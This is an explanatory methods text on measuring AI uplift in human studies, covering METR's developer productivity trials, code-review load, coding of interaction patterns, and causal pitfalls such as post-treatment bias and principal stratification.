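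Comparing two models' answers helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree 52% of the time, and their shared answer is right in 69% of those cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 60% of the time. A participant who saw them agree would then become more confident in an answer that was no more reliable than one model's alone.

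What people say about how much they rely on an AI system is only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A questionnaire could identify people who generally tend to trust a model, but researchers need to match the model's replies to participants' decisions to find out which answers they accepted.

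## Where the time goes when participants work with a model

Participants spend time asking a model for answers and checking them. In a trial that measures speed, a participant who correctly accepts or rejects every answer can still finish later than they would have without the model.

To help explain differences in uplift, researchers split the time spent on a task into the participant's own work, writing messages, waiting for replies, reviewing the output and idle time. The table shows this split for an invented programmer who fixes a bug in 60 minutes without AI and 71 minutes with it.

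| Activity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 60 min | 35 min | −25 |
| Writing messages | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Waiting for replies | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Reviewing output | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Idle | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Total | 60 min | 71 min | +11 |

The model saves the programmer 25 minutes of work but adds 36 minutes of other activity, so the fix takes 11 minutes (18%) longer.

The figures don't identify a single cause of the slowdown. The fix would take 59 minutes without the 12 minutes of reviewing, and 55 without the messages and the waiting. Skipping the review might not save 12 minutes, since an unnoticed error could take 20 minutes to debug. A faster model would cut the waiting, but if the programmer was using that time to plan the next step, the planning would then add to the time they spend on their own work.

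The categories also overlap. Time spent debugging the model's code may count as own work, so the model may have caused some of the 35 minutes. A hard bug takes more messages, more reviewing and more own work, so confounding by need affects minutes as well as message counts. To measure what one part contributes, researchers would have to vary it at random, for instance by giving some tasks a slower model.

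### 16 developers on their own projects

The most detailed breakdown so far of how participants spent their time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly bug fixes and new features, and each task took about two hours.

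The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. When AI was allowed, developers could still choose not to use it, but they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Even afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. In a later update, METR (2026) gives the interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small.

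Becker and colleagues estimate the slowdown with this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of the time needed without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown means β is about 0.174. Including the forecast makes a big difference to the estimate. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but the AI-allowed tasks also happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks.

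Developers reported their own times, which may be inaccurate, but the screen recordings gave a similar slowdown. On the recorded tasks, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports.

### Labelling the screen recordings

To see where the time went, METR paid people who knew how to program to watch recordings of developers at work and label each activity to within about ten seconds. The labellers used 27 detailed categories. For AI use, these covered writing the prompt, waiting, reading the output, keeping or rejecting it, and cleaning up any code the developer kept. Developers often switch between reading and writing code within seconds, so labellers recorded whichever took more than half of a stretch of time.

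The researchers labelled 143 hours of video, or 29% of the developers' working time. They then excluded tasks on which a developer had violated the AI ban, recordings broken for more than a tenth of their length, and recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI.

These tasks are not typical of the experiment. Labellers started with the shortest recordings, and many developers did not record small changes they made after a colleague's review. Newman (2025) reports in *Not So Fast*, based on correspondence with the researchers, that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The accounting of time is therefore weakest for the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

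With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more of the time.

Newman points out that these are shares of a longer total. If testing takes 20% of both a 100-minute task and a 119-minute task, it takes almost four minutes longer in the second. On a 119-minute task, 9% is about 11 minutes and 4% is about 5. Together they come close to the 19 extra minutes, but they can't be said to account for most of the slowdown, because developers also saved time on coding and lost time elsewhere.

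Some of the idle time may really be waiting. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI generated code, and Newman suggests that waiting may make people lose concentration. If so, a faster model could save more than the 4% that labellers recorded as waiting.

### The cost of rejected code

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. A low acceptance rate may mean that the developers were careful, but each rejection still takes time. If requesting, waiting for and reading a piece of code takes five minutes, and developers keep 44% of what they get, they spend 5/0.44, or about 11 minutes, for each piece they keep. The tool then saves time only if each kept piece saves them more than 11 minutes of work, after subtracting the time they spend cleaning it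 up.

The five-minute figure is invented, and the actual time lost varies a great deal. According to Newman, the acceptance rate also counts autocomplete suggestions, which a developer can dismiss in a second or two. At the other extreme, one developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it himself.

### Grading 21 explanations

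Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and that the evidence on the other ten was unclear. The table lists examples from each group.

| Possible explanation | Judgment | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI | Likely | They forecast a 24% saving and later estimated 20% |
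| Developers already knew the code very well | Likely | The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task |
| The projects were large and complex | Likely | They averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers said AI did worse on complex code |
| AI output was unreliable | Likely | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of generations |
| Developers did more on each task with AI | Unclear | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but those who said they did more were slowed less |
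| Developers lacked skill with the tools | Unclear | Those with and without Cursor experience were slowed by similar amounts |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Unlikely | Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still slowed by 24% |
| Developers used AI when it was forbidden | Unlikely | Labellers found this in 3 of 54 recordings |

The evidence for familiarity is better than the evidence for most of the other explanations, because developers rated their experience of each task before METR assigned it. The fifth likely explanation, that AI missed unwritten knowledge about a project, rests on what developers said. Excessive expectations may explain why developers kept using tools that slowed them down, but not why the tools were slow to work with.

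These comparisons are imprecise, and the researchers warn against relying on any one of them. For example, a possible sign that practice with Cursor helps weakened after one developer corrected his reported experience. At publication, the only developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later said he had more than 100 hours, and adding his tasks reduced the apparent speed-up to roughly zero.

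Developers were better at judging where AI would help than how much. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more, but the less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down. They might have lost less time if they had used AI only on tasks where they expected it to help most.

### Developers who do not want to work without AI

The experiment tested tools from early 2025. According to Newman, none of the developers had yet adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, agents that can write and test code with little supervision. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when such tools were spreading. It covered 57 developers, including ten from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks.

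This time the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown, and METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

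An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold tasks back. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts 70 of them to 57 minutes each and the other 30 to 15 minutes each. The average falls to 44.4 minutes, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but the experiment can't measure AI's effect on the others.

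Some developers also did not finish tasks that METR had assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the tasks that would take longest by hand, the tasks they finish without AI are unusually quick, and AI looks less useful than it is.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that participants do not choose. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding back the work best suited to AI, but would be less like the developers' normal work.

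### Several agents at once

Agents also make it harder to time each task in a trial. Developers in METR's second experiment often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

A developer might have three tasks that would each take 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, each would need ten minutes of instructions, 30 minutes of the agent's work and ten minutes of review. If the developer starts the agents one after another, then reviews their work in the same order, the last review ends 70 minutes after the developer began.

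| Measure | Without AI | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to finish, per task | 40 min | 50 min | 25% longer |
| Developer's active time, per task | 40 min | 20 min | 50% shorter |
| Time to finish all three tasks | 120 min | 70 min | 42% shorter |

The same afternoon can therefore count as a slowdown or a large speed-up, depending on how time is counted. In its first experiment, METR asked developers for their active time, which avoids counting the agent's 30 minutes as the developer's. But active time leaves out the time lost in switching between tasks, and people who keep switching may not know how much time to record for each task.

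Randomly assigning individual tasks makes this harder to solve. While an agent works on a task that allows AI, the developer may be working on one that forbids it, and interruptions from the agent could slow down the second task. The experiment would then record a longer time for the task without AI, even though AI caused the delay. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout would avoid this. But METR notes that this design is less precise and that even more developers might refuse to take part.

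### Time that moves to reviewers

Researchers can also count how much people produce in a month instead of timing each task. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, did this at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. They counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. Their study is observational because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

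The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the output of 451 developers before and after they started using it. They adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, which they estimated partly from another 113 developers who never started using it. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use.

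Most of this gain comes from a link between output and accumulated use, which may exist because productive developers accumulate use faster. Estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The two lowest estimates come from methods designed for cases where people start at different times, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending on AI tools.

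The number of pull requests to review grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though faults that take longer to appear would not show up in that figure.

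After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than the same developers' other pull requests in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting in a queue, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 20% more time working on them.

Records of how individual participants spend their time leave out the time other people spend reviewing their work. In its first experiment, METR counted the time developers spent on fixes after a review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and nine without, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing. If AI saves a developer 20 minutes but adds 15 minutes to the reviewer's work, the developer's records show a gain of 20 minutes, while the team gains only five.

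## Sorting participants by how they work with the model

Two participants with the same message count, share of accepted answers and finishing time can still work with the model in quite different ways. One has it write the whole solution, while the other writes her own and asks the model to explain what she doesn't understand. To study such differences, researchers label what each participant does, group participants by these labels and compare the groups' results.

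### Labelling the record

A researcher first divides each transcript or recording into units, such as single messages, whole conversations or timed events on a screen. The choice of unit can change how a participant is classified. If she asks for a complete program in one message and then asks nine questions about it, delegation makes up 10% of her messages but 100% of her code.

The researcher then writes a codebook, which lists the labels and defines when each applies. In the written biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, the codebook has a label for verifying the model's output, which applies when participants say they checked something from the model before using it, but not when they only express doubt. Without that exclusion, one coder might count "I wasn't sure the model was right" as verification and another might not.

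Either people or a language model then apply the labels. To find out whether the labels mean the same thing to different readers, two coders should label the same material independently. The percentage of units on which they agree can be misleading, though. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of messages as delegation, choosing them at random. They will agree on 82% of messages (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), almost always because neither marked the message. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

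alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example, alpha is 1 − 18/18, or zero. If the coders disagreed on only 5% of messages, alpha would be 1 − 5/18, or 0.72, and if they never disagreed, it would be 1.

Coders can disagree even about labels that seem obvious. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, in *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, sorted students' use of language models on course assignments into seven types, such as summarising a paper or improving the student's own text. Two of the researchers first labelled the students' reports independently, using an earlier version of the types, and their agreement was close to chance (alpha from −0.01 to 0.03). The researchers then redefined the types and discussed every disagreement until they settled on a label. They report no second round of independent labelling,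 so we don't know whether other coders would choose the same labels.

Random labelling mistakes make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose half of the participants verify the model's answers and score 70% on average, and the other half don't and score 50%. If coders put a fifth of each half in the wrong group, the group labelled as verifying averages 66% and the other 54%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Non-random mistakes can widen the gap instead, for example if coders are more likely to label participants as verifying when they know those participants succeeded.

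### Six patterns among 24 programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) combined this kind of labelling with a randomised trial. In the trial, 52 programmers attempted two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. All of them could search the web, but only half had an AI assistant, which was based on GPT-4o and could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI, so the trial measured what people learned as well as what they could produce with help.

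Access to the assistant reduced learning. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 27). The AI arm took about 23 minutes and the control arm about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, four of the 26 control participants ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI arm finished it.

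To find out why the assistant saved so little time, Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of 51 participants and noted the time of ten kinds of event, including questions to the assistant, web searches, pasted code and errors. Use varied widely. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* describes charts showing that participants sent between one and 15 messages and spent from under one minute to over ten minutes interacting with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin report a maximum of 11 minutes in total and six minutes on a single message. They counted from when a participant started typing until the answer appeared, so these times include thinking and waiting.

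They then sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI arm into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only had it write code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
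| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Shen and Tamkin call the first three patterns low-scoring and the others high-scoring, and conclude that people learn more when they stay mentally engaged. The table also helps explain why the time saving was small. The four people who only had the assistant write code were quick, but the four who kept asking it to fix or check their work were slower than the average control participant.

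### What such small groups can show

The highest group score, 86%, is the average of two people's scores. The trial's published effect size implies that individual scores within each arm had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The standard error of a group's average is then 21/√n, which is about 15 points for two people, 10 for four and 8 for seven. The 95% interval around 86% runs from about 57% to the maximum of 100%. The trial therefore can't show that asking questions after receiving code (86%) works better than asking for explanations along with it (68%).

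The contrast between the high-scoring and low-scoring patterns is harder to dismiss. The three best groups average 73% and the three worst 33%, a gap of 40 points. Because the researchers divided the groups into high and low by score, some gap would appear even if the patterns had nothing to do with learning. But with six groups of these sizes, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 15 points.

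That calculation assumes that the scores did not affect how participants were grouped. Shen and Tamkin say they based the patterns on the type and number of messages, messages per task and active coding time. But they do not describe hiding the scores from whoever did the sorting, and the participants' recordings included the quiz. Some cases must have been close. For example, a participant who asks for explanations during the first task and mostly for code during the second could belong in either the second or the fifth row of the table. Researchers who knew that this person had scored 68% might have been more inclined to see an effort to understand and choose the fifth row. Moving one such person to the second row would raise that row's average from 35% to about 42%.

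The patterns also fit the scores surprisingly well. Assuming scores varied as much in the AI arm as in the control arm, the six patterns account for more than four-fifths of the variation in the AI arm, whereas random groups of the same sizes would account for about a fifth. Perhaps the way people use an assistant for half an hour matters that much, but we would also expect such a close fit if the scores had influenced the sorting. Shen and Tamkin have published their annotated transcripts, so coders who don't know the scores could repeat the sorting.

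The names of the patterns can be misleading too. The four people in the debugging group sent at least five messages each, or at least 20 in total. The researchers labelled only nine messages in the entire AI arm as debugging requests, so most of this group's messages must have been about something else. Similarly, seven people asked only conceptual questions, but only four people in the whole arm mostly wrote their own code, so at least three of the seven must have pasted or copied code from the assistant's replies.

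Those nine debugging messages also contribute to one of the paper's statistical findings. Participants who used a larger share of their messages for debugging scored lower on the quiz (a correlation of −0.41, p = 0.043) and took longer (0.43, p = 0.033). The total number of messages had no clear link with either outcome. A standard correction for these four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of them meets that threshold. Comparing the six patterns in pairs would add 15 more tests for each outcome, enough to expect one or two false positives in total.

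Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The median participant encountered three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. Because the researchers assigned access at random, they can attribute this difference to the assistant. They can be less certain that encountering fewer errors caused the AI group's lower scores.

The control group spent more time actively writing code than the AI arm and scored higher, but within each arm, people who spent more time writing code scored lower. The researchers attribute the pattern within arms to experienced programmers, who needed less time and already knew more.

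### Labels taken from participants' reflections

Zhang and colleagues used a much longer list of behaviours. They describe 28 measures of participants' writing: 21 yes-or-no labels and seven numbers, such as word count and the number of sources mentioned. A language model applied the labels, mainly to the reflections that participants wrote after each task. The researchers did not tell it which participants had AI access, though a reflection that mentions asking Gemini reveals this. The results tables contain a 22nd label, the unreliable one for refusals by the participants' AI model, which the codebook doesn't define.

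These labels describe what people chose to write about in their reflections, not what they did in the chats. One mention of checking is enough to count someone among the 83.1% labelled as verifying the models' output, so that figure depends heavily on how much each person wrote. Someone who mentions checking in 10% of their reflections has a 10% chance of receiving the label after one reflection and an 88% chance after 20. The ten people who took the written tests did many tasks each, while most of the others did only one.

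Zhang and colleagues compared 22 measures between conditions, and 15 differed significantly, far more than chance would produce. For example, people with AI mentioned more sources and wrote more plans for next steps. These comparisons can show how access changed what people wrote, but not which people in the AI arm gained most.

Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access increased the share of responses in which participants corrected a major error by 37.2 percentage points, with an interval from 5.6 to 66.5. They suggest that correcting errors may explain more of the improvement than explanations or finding information. Yet only 16.9% of participants with AI ever received that label. Both figures can be right only if this minority wrote more than a third of the responses. The mismatch is larger for gratitude, which has an estimated increase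 of 45 points even though only 10.4% of participants with AI ever expressed it. This may be because statistical models often give unstable estimates for rare labels.

No published estimate supports the claim that novices who deferred more to the models did better. The label closest to deference is the one for asking a model for a direct answer, but no label measures deference itself. The paper's tables either compare writing with and without AI or list how common each label was, and none relates a label to participants' scores.

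The claim is plausible, since the best models working alone outscored novices on most of the tests. A researcher could check it directly with the trial's data by seeing, for each question, whether the participant's next half-hourly guess matched the model's answer in the chat log. The researcher could then compare the scores of participants who often matched the model with the scores of those who rarely did.

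### When the label already contains success

The largest study of this kind, by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin, analysed 1.4 million AI interactions by 2,500 KPMG employees over eight months (Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2026). According to Digital Today, OpenAI's o1 model evaluated each conversation, and the researchers extracted more than 50 variables. They classified about 5% of employees as sophisticated users.

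Deccan Herald reports that the researchers used more than 30 signals to define good use, including how complex the tasks were, how employees wrote their prompts and how they refined the answers. The users they classed as sophisticated returned to AI often, kept refining its output, made ambitious first requests and chose their tools deliberately. At least part of this result is circular, because the researchers classed people as sophisticated partly for refining answers repeatedly.

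Texas Public Radio's *New study shows who is getting the most out of using AI* (2026) goes further and says that these users produced better and more efficient work. Neither this article nor Deccan Herald's mentions any measure of the work apart from the conversations. To support the claim, the researchers would need a separate measure, such as grades from managers who had not seen the chats. They would also need to know how good the employees' work was without AI, since people who set themselves ambitious tasks may have been strong performers already.

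About 125 of the 2,500 employees (5 percent) were sophisticated users, and any comparison with the rest depends on that group. The average of 560 interactions per employee lets the researchers describe individual habits in detail, but it also makes the study look more precise than it is. CIO Dive reports the claim that companies can turn the behaviours into benchmarks and teach them. They may well be teachable, but the study only observed employees, so it can't show that teaching the behaviours would improve anyone's work.

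Labels in the other studies also depend partly on whether participants succeeded. Shen and Tamkin describe the people who asked only conceptual questions as resolving their errors on their own, which would have been difficult for someone who had failed to understand Trio. Zhang and colleagues' codebook defines correcting a major error as finding and fixing a flaw that would have changed the outcome, so a participant who looks just as hard for mistakes but misses them does not get the label. Researchers can reduce this problem by labelling the attempt rather than its result, for instance "compared the answer with another source" instead of "corrected the answer".

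### One person, several patterns

People rarely use a model in only one way, so researchers need a rule for assigning each person to a group, and that rule can matter as much as the group labels.

Park and colleagues studied 68 undergraduates on a course about reading and criticising research papers. Students could use AI for take-home assignments if they reported how, but not in the three midterm exams. Only 23 reported using it. The researchers grouped these students by the kind of help they sought most often. Fourteen mostly had the model produce summaries, ideas or whole answers, seven mostly asked it to improve or check their own work, and two sought both kinds equally often. This rule puts a student who made four requests of the first kind and three of the second in the same group as one who made ten of the first and none of the second.

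The seven who mostly brought their own work scored about ten percentage points higher than the 14 on the first midterm, but the gap later closed. The researchers didn't test the gap for significance because the groups were so unequal in size. The spread of scores on the first midterm implies a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, so the initial gap could be due to chance.

Park and colleagues also divided the 23 by how often they used AI. Sixteen had used it in 5% to 33% of the assignments they submitted and seven in at least half, and the researchers put the cut-off between these two groups. The frequent users scored seven or eight points lower on each midterm, a difference that could again be due to chance in groups this small. One of the seven had submitted only three of 13 assignments and used AI for all of them. A student who used it for four assignments out of 12 would be in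 the low-use group despite having used it for more assignments. Someone who skips most of the coursework may also do badly in exams for reasons unrelated to AI.

The comparison between users and non-users involves more people. Users averaged 71% on the first midterm and non-users 80% (p = 0.016), but by the third midterm users averaged 80% and non-users 82%. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned to use AI in ways that did not hold them back. Students may also have become more familiar with the exam whether or not they used AI, and weaker students may have been more likely to use AI from the start.

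Individual students' histories vary too much to support a simple rule. One frequent user tried every kind of help except having the model write whole answers, and their midterm scores rose from 69% to 72% and then 79%. Another student used AI only for summaries, and their scores fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%. Park and colleagues use the second case to illustrate what relying on summaries can do, but the student might also have stopped reading the papers because they were already struggling.

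When someone changes how they work, researchers can compare that person's results under each pattern instead of giving the person a single label. Four people in Shen and Tamkin's trial asked questions during the first Trio task and had the assistant write the code for the second. Each quiz question covered only one task, so the researchers could compare each person's scores on the two tasks' questions, much as in a crossover design. The control arm's scores would show whether the second task's questions were harder. The paper says these four did badly largely because they had mastered none of the concepts in the second task, but it does not give their scores for each task.

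## Why comparing users within the AI arm does not show cause

Message counts, acceptance rates and labels such as "asked only conceptual questions" are all post-treatment variables, and most have no counterpart in the control arm. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of access varied with biology experience and reasoning, but their table lists "n/a" for tokens and uploaded images because controls had no model to use. The link between tokens and success therefore describes who succeeded within the AI arm and does not show who benefited from being in it.

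Some researchers try to avoid this problem by adjusting for the amount of use, or by excluding participants who hardly used the model. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn political scientists against both. They list three common mistakes: controlling for a post-treatment variable, removing participants based on one, and analysing subgroups defined by one.

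### How adjusting for use distorts uplift

In the earlier example, half of the AI arm uses the model heavily. Heavy users succeed 40% of the time with the model and 20% without it, light users 80% and 70%, so the average uplift is 15 percentage points. Now suppose that heavy users send 30 messages a day and light users send ten, and that a researcher fits this equation:

success = α + β × AI + γ × messages

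The variable AI is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. Controls send no messages, so α is their success rate, 45%. In the AI arm, heavy users send 20 more messages than light users and their success rate is 40 points lower, so γ is −2 points per message. The equation then fits both groups only if β is 55 points (45 + 55 − 20 = 80 for light users, and 45 + 55 − 60 = 40 for heavy users).

The 55 points are a prediction for someone who has access and sends no messages, and the example contains no such person. It is wrong to conclude that access raises success by 55 points or that each message then lowers it by two.

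Leaving people out is no better, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Apparent uplift | True uplift for the people in the AI arm who are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI arm against all controls | 15 points | 15 points |
| Heavy users against all controls | −5 points | 20 points |
| Light users against all controls | 35 points | 10 points |

Random assignment makes the whole AI arm similar to the whole control arm, but the heavy users alone may differ from the control arm, which also includes people who would have been light users.

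The same problem can arise when the variable exists in both arms. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment that saves weak patients who would otherwise have died. The treated survivors are then weaker on average than the control survivors, so comparing only survivors could make a good treatment look harmful.

Internet searches pose the same problem in the laboratory trial. A participant who makes 50 searches a day despite having access to models from three companies is probably unusually thorough or unusually stuck, while a control participant who makes 50 may be typical. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of access varied with the number of YouTube searches and found no significant difference (P = 0.38). But access may have changed how much people searched, so this test is harder to interpret than the one for prior biology experience,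 which access could not have changed.

Adjusting for use would be valid if use were as good as random among people in the same arm with the same baseline traits, as Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) explain for intermediate variables in general. This assumption is hard to believe when participants choose when to ask for help.

Even a trait that seems fixed can bias the results if researchers measure it after treatment. A participant who has spent a week with a model may rate her own experience with AI differently from one who has not. Measuring the trait beforehand avoids this, but the questions may influence how people behave in the trial. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* and calculate how far each bias could shift an estimated interaction. One design they consider randomly assigns each person to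 answer the questions before or after the treatment.

### The people who kept attending

For the cell-culture task, Hong and colleagues report P = 0.059 for everyone they randomised and P = 0.025 for the participants who kept attending. Only the second is below the usual 5% threshold. Both values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them.

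| | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 points |
| Kept attending | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 points |
| Left out | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | −1.3 points |

The AI arm has 11 more successes than the control arm in both analyses. Leaving out the people who stopped attending removed 11 failures from the AI arm and 10 from the control arm, so the same 11 extra successes make a bigger difference to the success rates of the smaller groups.

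Researchers call this a per-protocol analysis because it covers only the people who followed the trial's plan. It would give a fair answer for people who would keep attending in either arm, if access to the models did not affect who stayed. Suppose access led three people to drop out who would have stayed to the end as controls, and that these three would have failed with the models even if they had stayed. The AI arm's figure should then be 51 of 67, which would raise P to about 0.07. Attendance records can't rule this out because they don't show who would have stayed in the other arm.

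The researchers planned the analysis in advance, and a committee that did not know the assignments decided who qualified. This prevents anyone from picking participants to get a better result, but it does not address participants' own decisions to leave. The definition also included anyone who succeeded at all five tasks before the end, however few sessions they attended, so success could determine who counted. This seems to have made no difference, because according to the paper all 128 people in the analysis attended at least 35 sessions.

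Participants in the AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), which is further evidence of a benefit. This analysis starts with everyone randomised, but it has to assume that people who left would have had similar later chances of success to those who stayed.

### Finding would-be heavy users among the controls

Medical trials have had these problems for much longer. *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification* (2024) describes trials as "broken" when patients don't take the assigned treatment, die before researchers can measure the outcome, or have missing results. Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). It groups people by how they would behave under each assignment, rather than by how they behaved under the one they got.

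M(1) is how heavily a person would use the model if they had access. Every control has an M(1), just as everyone has a blood group whether or not it has been tested. We observe M(1) only in the AI arm, but assignment does not change it. Both arms therefore include people who would use the model heavily, and comparing those with access to those without gives the uplift that access causes in this group. Frangakis and Rubin call such groups principal strata. In general, these groups are defined by how a person would behave in each arm, but controls here cannot use the model, so M(1) is enough to define them.

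Would-be heavy users are hard to identify among the controls. One method predicts who they are from traits recorded before the trial. The researcher uses data from the AI arm to estimate the probability of heavy use for each combination of traits, called the principal score, and then gives each control the score that matches their traits.

Here is an example with 100 beginners and 100 experienced people in each arm.

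| | Heavy users in the AI arm | Success of heavy users | Success of light users | Success of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80 of 100 | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| Experienced | 20 of 100 | 70% | 80% | 70% |

Beginners have a principal score of 0.8 and experienced people one of 0.2. To estimate how heavy users would have done without the model, the researcher counts each beginner in the control arm as 0.8 of a person and each experienced control as 0.2:

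(100 × 0.8 × 25% + 100 × 0.2 × 70%) / (80 + 20) = 34%

For light users, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the result is 61%. The researcher can now compare like with like.

| | Would-be heavy users | Would-be light users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the model | 50% | 74% |
| Estimated success without it | 34% | 61% |
| Estimated uplift | 16 points | 13 points |

Within the AI arm, heavy users do 24 points worse than light users, but they appear to gain slightly more once the controls are weighted.

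This result assumes principal ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, would-be heavy and would-be light users would do equally well without the model. Confounding by need would violate this assumption. Suppose that, without the model, would-be heavy users succeed 20% of the time if they are beginners and 50% if they are experienced, while would-be light users succeed 45% and 75% of the time. Beginners in the control arm would still succeed 25% of the time overall, and experienced controls 70%, so the researcher would see the same data. But the true uplifts would be 24 points for heavy users and five for light users.

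Without this assumption, a researcher can still set limits. In the example, 95 of the 200 controls succeeded, and 100 of the 200 would have been heavy users. If the traits were unknown, those 100 could include anywhere from none to all of the 95 successes, so heavy users' uplift could be anywhere from −45 to +50 points. Knowing the traits narrows this range. At least five of the 25 successful beginners must be would-be heavy users, because only 20 of the beginners are not. At most, all 25 successful beginners and 20 of the successful experienced people could be would-be heavy users. Heavy users' success rate without the model would therefore be between 5% and 45%, and their uplift between 5 and 45 points. Leaving sampling error aside, the data show that heavy users gained, but not that they gained more than light users.

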